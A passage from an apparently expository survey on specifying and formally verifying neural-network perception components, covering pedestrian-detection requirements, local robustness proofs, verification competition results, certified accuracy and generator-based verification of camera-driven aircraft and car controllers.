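A trained network is itself a finite formula that gives an answer for every image, so the claim that nobody can write down a specification also needs qualifying. The network still falls short of what Salay and Czarnecki require of a specification, which should cover a large set of cases, have a mathematically defined meaning, allow automated reasoning, and let a person grasp the limits of the set it describes. A network can meet the first two requirements and, with verification tools, part of the third. It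 fails the fourth, and nobody could use it as a standard for judging itself.

*Prophecy* (2025) introduces a tool that extracts rules from trained networks. The tool records which neurons are active over many inputs and infers preconditions that seem to guarantee a given output. The paper calls these rules "likely specifications" of the model. They can help engineers understand a network, but they describe what it does, which may differ from what it should do. If a detector missed wheelchair users, an accurate set of rules would reproduce that fault.

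A more defensible version of the second claim is that nobody has a description of pedestrian images that a person can check and that can be justified without labelled examples. The failed definitions support this well, but they don't show that such a description is impossible. A counting argument doesn't show it either. Almost all yes/no functions on images have no short description, because there are far more of them than there are short formulas, but pedestrian detection is not a typical function, since networks of modest size already approximate it.

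There is also a selection effect, since people rarely need a neural network for a task they can fully specify. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, makes this point about pictures of dogs. Salay and Czarnecki turn it into a rule that developers must program a safety requirement if they can specify it completely and programming gives an acceptable implementation. Under that rule, learned components end up mainly where specifications are missing.

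The third claim, about checking, concerns computation and applies even when the specification is easy to write. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) verified networks that suggest how a car should move on a motorway. The 84 inputs describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles and the road, so one line is enough to state the safety property that the suggested leftward speed must stay below a limit when there is a vehicle on the left. Finding the highest leftward speed took 5.4 seconds for a network with four layers of 10 neurons and 13,351 seconds, nearly four hours, for one with four layers of 50. With layers of 60, the tool timed out before finding the highest speed, but it could prove in about three hours that the speed never exceeded 3 metres per second.

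The difficulty of verification also varies with the kind of network and property. Bollig presents a specification language for which an algorithm can always decide whether a feed-forward ReLU network has a given property, and a part of that language that allows efficient checking. Bollig also presents a problem about recurrent networks that no algorithm can decide. These results do not depend on whether anyone can define a pedestrian, and even a perfect verifier would not help an engineer who had no property to check.

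### Labelled data as the specification

One reply is that thousands of human-labelled images already serve as a specification. Cheng and colleagues take roughly this view. They argue that a neural network's specification combines data with conventional rules, such as traffic rules, and that certification must include a new task of validating the data.

Their own experiment shows how much the data can leave unspecified. They first checked that the training data never showed a car moving left into an occupied lane. They then trained several networks on this data, which was supposed to serve as the specification, and were surprised that not all of them satisfied the safety property. Among the five networks for which the tool found a maximum, the highest leftward speed towards an occupied lane ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second.

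Spanfelner and colleagues give a simpler example in which a few points generated by a sine curve lie close to a straight line. A model that fits the line is correct on every sample but badly wrong elsewhere.

The labels also need a specification. Hawkins and colleagues consider a requirement to locate each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres. Annotators need to know which point of the body to mark and what to do when a parked car hides half of it. A suitable instruction is to mark the part of the pedestrian nearest the roadway. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes a systematic way of writing such instructions. These instructions make labels more consistent, but they rely on the annotator to know what "pedestrian" means.

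### Human judgement as the reference

That reliance suggests another reply, which is to define the correct answer as the one a competent person would give. This is sensible for testing. Salay and Czarnecki point out that everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians, so a reviewer could spot bad logic in a readable classifier without a written specification. But verification requires a formula that covers all the images in a region at once, and a person can only judge images one by one. Human judgement can therefore support statistical bounds from sampling, but not a proof about images nobody has looked at.

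People also disagree about labels, and the way they settle disagreements changes the standard. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three specialists labelled retinal images. The model's error fell by 30% in relative terms when the researchers had the same specialists agree on labels through discussion instead of taking their majority vote. Annotators may well also disagree about whether a figure at dusk, 80 metres away and partly behind a van, is a pedestrian, even though pedestrians are easier to recognise than eye disease.

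### A requirement that engineers can measure

Hawkins and colleagues show how far a written requirement can go. They begin with a demand on the component: when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, it shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The component marks each pedestrian with a rectangle called a bounding box, so they turn the demand into a limit on size. No box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. If w and h are the width and height of the component's box, and w* and h* those of the smallest box, then

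w ≤ 1.1 w* and h ≤ 1.1 h*.

For a pedestrian who fills 40 × 100 pixels, the component's box may be at most 44 × 110 pixels. A tester can check this limit on any labelled image, which makes it a clear improvement on "correct position".

The requirement is still incomplete. It limits only the boxes the component produces, so a component that produced none would satisfy it. A one-pixel box in the sky would also pass if testers compared it with the smallest box around a real pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues cover some of these cases with further requirements, including that positions be within 5 pixels of the true ones and that the component detect any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.

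More importantly for a proof, w* and h* are not properties of the component or simple functions of the pixels. They depend on which pixels belong to the true pedestrian. Someone must decide whether an umbrella counts, or a leg behind a parked car, and must first know that the shape is a person. The requirement has the form

for every scene s and every image x of s: acceptable(s, F(x)),

and the verifier has x but not s. A tester gets s from a human label. A proof over all images would need a formula for s, which is the missing specification again.

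More elaborate requirements have the same structure. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) adds to a pedestrian-detection requirement the bounded set of operating conditions, such as levels of sensor noise, in which it must hold. These conditions clarify where the requirement applies but do not further define "pedestrian". *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) translates requirements for an aircraft perception system into a formal logic of probability. One requires that a runway detector, once accurate, remain accurate for 10 time units with a probability above 99%. The logic gives "remains" and "probability" exact meanings, but "accurate" still means agreement with the real runway. Another requirement, as printed, is that runway intrusions be detected with a probability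 above 0.99%, presumably a slip for 99%. Formal notation makes such mistakes easy to see but does not prevent them.

### Asking for any object instead

Another reply is to accept that "pedestrian" cannot be completely specified and to change the requirement. Salay and Czarnecki contrast "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", which they regard as impossible to specify completely, with "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which they think engineers could specify and program. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that stops for all obstacles stops for all pedestrians. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* applies a similar idea to the whole vehicle, for which keeping a minimum distance from any object should be straightforward to specify. Safety envelopes also use this idea, with a simple programmed component that keeps the system safe whatever the learned one does.

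Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that "any object" may not be simple to specify, because for most driving conditions no complete description exists of all objects and their possible shapes. Engineers instead list the relevant ones, such as cars, bikes, pedestrians and wheelchairs, and cannot tell when the list is complete. This is a strong objection to a camera-based detector that has to recognise each kind of object, but a weaker one to Salay and Czarnecki's version, which uses radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). An engineer can then define an obstacle as anything solid enough to return a signal from within 10 metres, without listing kinds of object. This definition answers the objection largely because it uses distances instead of pixels, and distances also made the aircraft specification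 possible.

A rule that counts every return as an obstacle makes the car more cautious, so it will also stop for a drifting plastic bag or a cloud of steam. Marko and colleagues warn that worst-case assumptions can reduce performance so far that they create new dangers, for example when other drivers react with risky overtaking. Some decisions also depend on knowing what the obstacle is. Salay and Czarnecki mention a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and needs to know which is the pedestrian. More routinely, a car should expect a person at the kerb to move unpredictably and a bollard to stay where it is. The stricter requirement can therefore support part of the safety argument, but a car that drives usefully among people will still need the component that nobody can fully specify.

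### Incompleteness in ordinary software

The last reply, which has some merit, is that conventional requirements are incomplete as well, so authorities are holding learned components to a standard that nothing meets. Delseny and colleagues say that any definition outside mathematics has the ambiguity they found in "pedestrian". Spanfelner and colleagues describe an airbag whose designers had defined an accident as acceleration above a threshold in a certain direction. A pothole produced the same acceleration, so the software opened the airbag, exactly as its specification required, and the car crashed.

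However, the airbag's specification was complete for the purposes of verification, because it fixed an output for every acceleration and engineers could prove that the code met it. Its fault was using "acceleration" to stand for "accident", a simplification that someone could write down, examine and dispute before the car was built. Spanfelner and colleagues think that engineers can estimate the effect of such a simplification in advance. Engineers cannot do this for an underspecified model, even in theory, because training fills in the missing part only after they have made most of the design decisions.

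Bennaceur and colleagues put the difference in terms of an older formula from requirements engineering,

D, S ⊨ R.

If the assumptions D about the world hold and the machine meets its specification S, the requirement R is satisfied. In one example, R is that a car avoids hitting pedestrians, and D includes the assumption that pedestrians are visible. For the airbag, S was exact but D was wrong. For a pedestrian detector, D is uncertain and much of S is missing, so engineers cannot always tell whether a failure came from D or S.

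Bennaceur and colleagues give up on completeness and refine the specification as failures come to light. Engineers can respond to a failure by retraining the detector, revising the requirement or narrowing the assumptions. To find failures, they varied pedestrian size, clothing, crossing direction and weather in a driving simulator and looked for cases where the car did not brake properly. These cases included small children, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. They treat extreme fog, for instance, as a sign that the assumptions were too loose, and they claim completeness only relative to the scenarios they searched. This is a practical way to find omissions, but it relies on people to decide which failures fall outside the intended conditions. Each time they exclude one, the guarantee becomes easier to meet and covers less of what happens on the road.

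## Proving that small changes to an image do not matter

Engineers who cannot specify the right answer for every image can still specify how the answers for similar images should relate. If a network recognises a stop sign in a photograph, it should still do so when every pixel is slightly lighter or darker. Researchers call this property local robustness, and most proofs about image networks concern it. Interest in it grew out of adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Engineers can specify the property with only a labelled photograph and a limit on how far the pixels may change, without defining a stop sign.

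### One photograph and its neighbours

A network f gives each class i a score f_i(x) for an image x and answers with the highest-scoring class. Following Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, the network is robust at an image x with correct label y and distance ε if

for every image x′: if |x′_j − x_j| ≤ ε for every pixel value j, then f_y(x′) > f_i(x′) for every class i ≠ y.

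Unlike "shows a pedestrian", the first half is a precondition that a computer can check. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so within a distance of 8/255, each value can rise or fall by up to eight brightness levels.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so one proof at that distance covers up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images.

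### Two pixels by hand

Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness x₁ = 0.8 on the left and x₂ = 0.2 on the right. A network sorts such images into "edge" and "plain" with one layer of two nodes:

edge = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
plain = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The scores are 1.4 and 1.0, so the answer is "edge".

Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel with a range and computes the resulting range for each node. With ε = 0.05, the left pixel lies between 0.75 and 0.85 and the right one between 0.15 and 0.25. The edge score is lowest when the left pixel is darkest and the right one is brightest, which gives 2 × 0.75 − 0.25 = 1.25. The highest possible plain score is 0.85 + 0.25 = 1.1. ReLU leaves these positive numbers unchanged, though it would turn a range of −0.2 to 0.3 into 0 to 0.3. Since 1.25 is greater than 1.1, "edge" scores higher than "plain" for every image in the region, and the property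 holds. In a deeper network, the ranges from one layer become the inputs to the next.

Larger distances give different results:

| ε | Edge score | Plain score | Verdict from intervals | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.25 to 1.55 | 0.9 to 1.1 | proved | robust |
| 0.10 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 0.8 to 1.2 | unknown | robust |
| 0.15 | 0.95 to 1.85 | 0.7 to 1.3 | unknown | not robust |

At 0.10 the ranges overlap, but the network is still robust. The edge score exceeds the plain score by x₁ − 2x₂, which is at least 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Interval bounds cannot show this because they treat the two scores as independent. An edge score of 1.1 and a plain score of 1.2 cannot occur in the same image, since the first requires the left pixel to be 0.7 and the second requires it to be 0.9. At 0.15 the property is false, since an image with pixels 0.65 and 0.35 scores 0.95 for "edge" and 1.0 for "plain".

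### Proved, refuted or unknown

Interval bound propagation is an incomplete method. It can return a proof, but when it fails, the engineer does not learn whether the network violates the specification or the bounds were too loose. A complete verifier, such as Reluplex, returns either a proof or a counterexample unless it runs out of time.

Leading tools combine the two approaches in a procedure called branch and bound. They compute quick bounds, split the problem wherever the bounds are inconclusive, and try again on each part. In the example with ε = 0.10, a tool could split the left pixel's range at 0.78. Below the split, the edge score is at least 1.1 and the plain score is at most 1.08. Above it, the edge score is at least 1.26 and the plain score is at most 1.2. The edge score is therefore higher throughout the region. Many tools also use tighter bounds that account for how each score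 depends on the pixels, which would have settled this example without a split.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs verifiers every year on shared problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks by July 2026.

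The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. These totals flatter the field a little, because nearly a third of the problems concern regions around sentences and use networks with only about 4,000 parameters. The image benchmarks are more informative:

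| Image networks | Parameters | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a large photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Residual networks, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Residual network, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| Traffic-sign networks with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36, all counterexamples |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |

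The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about two thousand times larger than the transformers, but some of its problems let only one pixel change. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound, and the benchmark's designers had removed the images that a simple method could verify. The designers also built a benchmark from a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO, which takes 52 × 52 pixel images. The property to prove is that at least one predicted box still finds the object, and α,β-CROWN proved it in 66 of 72 cases.

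In certification, a verifier's wrong answers matter as much as its score. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than any other tool. These proofs are hard to check because the benchmark designers had removed images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. The organisers penalised ACT for ten results on other benchmarks, NeuralSAT for 94 and α,β-CROWN for one. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. An engineer who submits a verifier's output to an authority therefore needs separate reasons to trust the verifier.

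One remedy is to make tools output proofs that another program can check, which Ladner and colleagues describe as a long-term goal. Another is to formally verify the tool itself, as in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). On handwritten digits, the certifier's result came within 0.3 percentage points of the best result from unverified tools. But its CIFAR-10 network classified only 57.7% of images correctly, about 30 points below the most advanced networks of its kind.

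### Certified accuracy

Researchers summarise many such proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. These are recent results on CIFAR-10:

| Distance | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Ladner and colleagues | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
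| 8/255 | Ladner and colleagues | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |

SortNet is designed to limit how fast its scores can change as the pixels change. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of this type the undisputed leaders at 8/255. Melis and colleagues compare methods for the more usual ReLU networks at that distance. All of them, including plain interval training, fall between 35.25% and 35.84%, so years of refinement have gained very little there.

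Even these figures require networks trained with the proof in mind. Melis and colleagues first trained a network only to resist attacks of up to 2/255. It classified 88.67% of images correctly, and a strong suite of attacks failed to cause errors on 72.41%. But a verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not prove the network robust on any of the first ten. They then trained a second network with a penalty based on interval bounds, which made proofs possible but lowered ordinary accuracy by more than nine percentage points. At 8/255 the drop was almost twenty points. A developer who wants a proof may therefore have to deploy a component that makes more mistakes on ordinary images.

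Figures for different kinds of distance are not comparable. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports 70.6% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 36/255. Euclidean distance combines the changes across the whole image, so this limit allows one pixel value to move by 36 levels, or all 3,072 to move by about two thirds of a level each.

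### Stability without correctness

A local robustness specification covers only the neighbourhoods of particular images. A camera in use will almost never produce an image within eight levels of a test photograph at every pixel, because a slight turn of the camera changes pixels along every sharp edge by more than that. Ladner and colleagues note that most competition benchmarks cover either small regions around data samples or part of the input space. One exception covers every state within set bounds, but its networks are for control tasks with two to six inputs. Certified accuracy on 10,000 test images is therefore a statistic about a sample, even though each proof is exact. Extending it to future images requires the same sampling assumptions as ordinary testing.

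Engineers could instead run a verifier on each image as it arrives. That image would have no label, so the proof could show only that small changes to it do not change the network's answer. A network that answers "no pedestrian" for every image would pass. Labels rule out this trivial solution for test images, but the proof then depends on the labels being correct. If an annotator has labelled a dog as a cat, a network that answers "cat" throughout the region around that image counts as certified.

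### When the true class changes

The definition also assumes that every image within distance ε of the original belongs to the same class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program looked for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and changed the original to look more like it while staying within the permitted distance. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new label.

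| Distance | Successful, by program | Successful, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested a published network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% at distance 0.4. On the program's 100 images, the network kept its original answer 96% of the time, which was broadly consistent with the proof, but its answers matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered images, its answers matched people's 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but for many of these images it guaranteed a wrong answer.

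A better distance would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, since anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled example. Defining "small" this way therefore requires the class specification that is missing.

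The result had little effect on the benchmark. In 2026, Melis and colleagues still certify MNIST networks at 0.3 and report 93.98% certified accuracy. If people see a different digit somewhere in the region for 21% of test images, as in the 2020 sample, then the certificate guarantees a wrong answer somewhere in the region for at least 15% of test images. That estimate is rough because the sample had only 100 digits.

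The objection is weaker for current results on colour photographs, because the distances are much smaller. A distance of 0.4 is 102 brightness levels. On CIFAR-10, the certificates cover changes of only 2 or 8 levels, well below the 25 that can reliably mislead people, according to evidence cited by Tramèr and colleagues. Changes that small probably don't alter the correct class, but few drivers would notice them, and the certificates don't cover fog or frost on a lens.

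### Changes that people tolerate

An alternative to measuring pixels is to ask which changes people can cope with. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) derive requirements this way in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They chose eight kinds of change that could cause a hazard, including frost, blur, brightness and image compression. They measured each change with an existing formula for perceived image quality, on a scale where 0 means no visible loss and values near 1 mean little of the original information is left.

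About 2,000 people saw images for a fifth of a second each and chose between "car" and "not a car". The researchers collected 80,000 answers, half on altered images and half on originals, and found the level t of each change at which human performance dropped significantly. For frost, accuracy held up to 0.84 and consistency with people's earlier answers up to 0.91. The first kind of requirement is then

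accuracy of f on images altered by at most t ≥ accuracy of f on the originals.

The second kind compares the network's answers before and after the change, so it needs no labels.

None of the 13 networks they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell short on accuracy by about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. Some of these shortfalls were smaller than their margins of error, so a few of these networks might have passed a larger test. On CIFAR-10, the shortfalls ranged from 0.8 to 8 points. One network came second of seven for accuracy on compressed images but last for consistency, the second requirement, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed this weakness.

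These requirements answer part of the 2020 objection, because the permitted range comes from human judgement and includes changes that matter on a road. However, they concern averages. People were about as accurate as usual at a frost level of 0.84, but some individual images at that level may have become unrecognisable. Proving that the network keeps its answer for every image up to the threshold could require it to give the wrong answer for some of them. Hu and colleagues therefore check their requirements by sampling. The results depend on how often each level of change occurs, and they assume all levels are equally common. The thresholds also apply only to the task and type of image in the experiment. For frost on the blurrier CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy threshold was 0.61.

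Verifiers can prove robustness to some realistic changes, but over far smaller ranges. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems. The camera movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers in less than a millionth of a second.

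## Describing images through generators, simulators and named concepts

A proof of local robustness covers small pixel changes to one photograph, but most requirements concern the scene in front of the camera, such as the distance to a lane marker. To state such requirements, several groups start with a description of the scene and use a program to draw the image from it, so they already know the correct answer.

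Let s be the state of the scene, such as a car's position and angle, and let z stand for anything else that changes the image, such as lighting. If G draws the image and F is the learned component, the property to prove has the form

for every s in S and every z in Z: acceptable(s, F(G(s, z))).

S and Z are ranges for a few numbers, which an engineer can write down. If G is itself a neural network, a verifier can treat G and F as one larger network with inputs s and z. The proof then covers every image that G can generate. It covers real camera images only to the extent that G generates what the camera would produce.

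### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues applied this idea to a taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. In the flight simulator X-Plane, a small aircraft rolls down a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. Software crops each image, converts it to greyscale and shrinks it to 8 × 16 pixels. From these 128 values, a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, p, and the error in its heading, θ. A formula then sets the steering angle:

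φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The researchers collected 10,000 simulator images with known p and θ and used them to train a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other. One, the generator, produces images, and the other is trained to distinguish them from the training images. This generator takes p, θ and two latent variables, extra inputs with no fixed meaning that capture differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a painted dash of the centre line is in view. Most verifiers could not handle the generator's layers, so the researchers trained a simpler network to imitate it and attached that network to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128.

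The verification then goes as follows:

1. Divide the states, with p from −11 to 11 metres and θ from −30 to 30 degrees, into 128 × 128 cells.
2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network can give for any state in the cell and any values of the latent variables.
3. Use the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next.
4. Repeat until the set of reachable cells stops changing.

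The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. The result is inconclusive when the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading within 10 degrees of straight, it settles near the centre line within 16 seconds.

This proof covers every starting state in the stated range and every image that the simplified generator can produce, even if the latent variables change arbitrarily from one image to the next. The training images came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. After seeing their first results, they also narrowed the range of the latent variables from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], because values near the ends produced images with visible flaws. That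 was reasonable, but it narrowed the claim and made the proof depend partly on their judgement of which images are realistic.

### Reducing overestimates

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) identifies two reasons why the method in the taxiing study overestimates where the aircraft can go.

One cause is that the method does not record which steering angle belongs to which state. Suppose an aircraft is between 0 and 2 metres to the right of the centre line, and the controller always corrects half of the offset. The aircraft must end up between 0 and 1 metre to the right. A verifier that keeps only the range of corrections, 0 to 1 metre leftwards, has to allow for a large correction at a small offset and no correction at a large one, so the range it computes runs from 1 metre left to 2 metres right. Cai and colleagues avoid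 this through composition, analysing the equations of motion together with the joined network so that each state stays linked to its correction.

The other cause is rounding, which enlarges the set of reachable states to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues reduce this by unrolling, which chains several control steps into one longer network and rounds only at the end. On the taxiing problem, the region where the aircraft settles shrank from 661 cells to 383 with composition, and to 240 when they also unrolled two steps.

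Rounding matters even more in Cai and colleagues' second example, a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle. They divided distance and speed into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. Without unrolling, they could not prove any cell safe, even one where the car was nearly 60 metres away and barely moving. Such a car covers at most 1.5 centimetres in one control step of 0.05 seconds, but because of rounding, the verifier must allow for it reaching the next cell, up to 60 centimetres closer. After about a hundred steps, the verifier cannot rule out a crash. With three steps unrolled, they proved 2,669 cells safe and found crashes in simulation from 3,463 others, which left 3,868 undecided. Halving the control rate to 10 steps per second cut the undecided share to 7.4% but slightly increased the number of cells from which the car crashed, a trade-off between ease of verification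 and performance that also occurs in certified robustness.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, classified every cell of this braking problem for greyscale images, proving 6,536 safe and finding at least one crash from each of the other 3,464. Much of the gain came from also working backwards from the crash states. The computation took 1,043 hours on graphics processors, for images of only 32 × 32 pixels.

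### Proving that an estimate is accurate

The taxiing and braking proofs concern the motion of the vehicle. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, used a generator to verify a perception network on its own. The network looks at a 16 × 16 black-and-white image from the driving simulator AirSim and estimates the car's distance d from a lane marker. The generator, which they call a decoder, draws the image from d and the car's angle θ. The property is

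for every d and θ in the range: |F(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres.

Nobody has to label the images, because the verifier chose d before the decoder drew them.

Serrano and colleagues divided the range into 400 cells. In 208 hours, their solver proved the property for 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and could not decide the other 126. Each counterexample is a position and an angle at which engineers can collect more training images. In another experiment, a latent variable controlled the width of a break in the painted line. The researchers used a different network and loosened the tolerance to half a metre, but the solver still proved the property for only 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88.

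Serrano and colleagues call their result correctness "modulo the decoder". The qualification matters because they trained the decoder and the perception network on the same 10,000 images. If those images lack worn markings or wet roads, both networks may fail in those conditions. Wing saw this risk in reusing a model's assumptions to describe its data.

### The simulator as the definition

CAMUS, by Girard-Satabin and colleagues, proposes replacing the learned generator in the formula with the simulator itself. The simulator g turns a configuration s, which lists the pedestrians, their positions, the weather and so on, into an image. Engineers can then formally define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, as whatever g draws when s contains one, but this definition depends on how the simulator draws pedestrians.

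Girard-Satabin and colleagues split the driving software into a perception unit p and a reasoning unit r. The perception unit must recover the configuration from the image to within a tolerance ε:

for every s in S: ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε.

Developers could prove this once and then verify r separately for each country's traffic rules. However, configurations that produce the same image can satisfy the formula only if they lie within 2ε of each other, so the formula must exclude, for example, pedestrians completely hidden behind a van. The proposal allows developers to limit the requirement to the parameters they care about, but a hidden pedestrian's position may be one of them.

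A successful proof would cover every image the simulator can produce. CAMUS is still far from achieving this for a realistic simulator, whose configurations may contain thousands or millions of variables. The 2019 paper has a tool for translating neural networks into logic but leaves the translation of simulators to future work. Its example is a small black-and-white image in which white pixels are obstacles and the network must raise an alarm if any appear in the bottom half. Girard-Satabin and colleagues postponed the results of this experiment and note that obstacles in such images already have a formal definition.

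For simple scenes, engineers can write the mapping from states to images by hand. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) build this mapping from geometric transformations and prove that their method of bounding the reachable states is sound. This avoids having to establish what a generator has learned. But according to Cai and colleagues, geometric camera models do not work for complex scenes, which are the scenes that are hard to specify.

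### Measuring the gap

A common objection to generators is that they replace one difficult task, specifying the images, with another, showing that the generator draws every relevant image. The researchers largely accept this. Cai and colleagues write that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world, and Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera. One advantage of using a generator is that engineers can test its coverage by comparing generated images with recorded ones.

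The taxiing study made this comparison by searching for the generator's closest match to each training image. It found no large differences for the chosen generator; the worst was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. The test also showed that a rejected generator produced only images of the stretches between the centre-line dashes. Such failures are dangerous because a generator that produces fewer kinds of image tends to make the proof easier.

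Even the better generator did not reproduce the training images exactly. Its four inputs can produce at most a four-dimensional surface within the 128-dimensional space of images. Nearly every camera image will lie off that surface, so the proof, taken literally, covers almost none of them. Engineers could also prove that the controller tolerates any change of up to a distance r from each generated image, but the taxiing study leaves combining the generator with pixel noise to future work. They would still need a statistical argument to show that future camera images lie within r of a generated image.

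Akinwande and colleagues compared several generators on images that they had kept out of training. Their own generators, which they call world models, use latent variables with physical meanings, such as lighting. A reviewer can dispute a range of lighting conditions, whereas a range of −0.8 to 0.8 for a meaningless input gives the reviewer nothing to check. The table shows structural similarity, a measure on which identical images score 1:

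| Task | Generator | Parameters | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | simplified GAN | 232,000 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | world model | 231,000 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | world model | 30,000 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | world model | 29,000 | 0.823 |

The comparison somewhat favours the world models, because Akinwande and colleagues trained them partly to score well on this measure. Still, the braking problem that they resolved completely uses the GAN with the lowest score in the table. For the more faithful colour world model, they had proved 4,677 cells safe, found crashes from 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all of which they had not yet analysed. They also had to replace the original perception network with one easier to verify.

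However, generated images can closely match the real ones and still make the controller act differently. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) also measured how much the generated images changed the controller's actions and the system's path. In a task where a simulated car has to climb a hill, a generator trained only to match the images led to an average action error of 0.248. Penalising differences in the controller's actions as well reduced the error to 0.018, although the images matched slightly less well. Engineers who compared only pixels would therefore have chosen the generator with the larger action error. But the added penalty partly fits the generator to a particular controller, so engineers might have to retrain it after changing the controller.

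With this training, the average difference between the paths was 0.07% to 0.8% of the range of states on three simple tasks, and 4.45% on a braking task. These are averages over 20 starting states, while a safety proof needs a bound on the worst case. The generator also has no latent variables, so it produces one image for each state. This made the verifier's bounds 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. Geng and colleagues argue that meaningless latent variables force the verifier to cover images that no camera would produce. Their criticism is fair, but a proof with one image per state also leaves out every change in light or weather.

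All these measurements compare generated images with simulated ones. The taxiing images came from X-Plane and the braking images from the driving simulator CARLA, and even the "real camera" in Geng and colleagues' comparison is simulated. None of these studies measures the further gap between the simulator and an actual camera. CAMUS would remove the gap between generator and simulator, but not the one between simulator and camera. Girard-Satabin and colleagues say only that the simulator must be realistic enough and cover sufficiently diverse situations.

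### Rules about wheels and ears

For a classifier of ordinary photographs, there is no short list of state variables that a generator could use to produce the inputs. Researchers have instead written rules for such networks in words and used a trained detector to decide when each word applies. This does not solve the grounding problem, because the detector's training data now determine what each word means.

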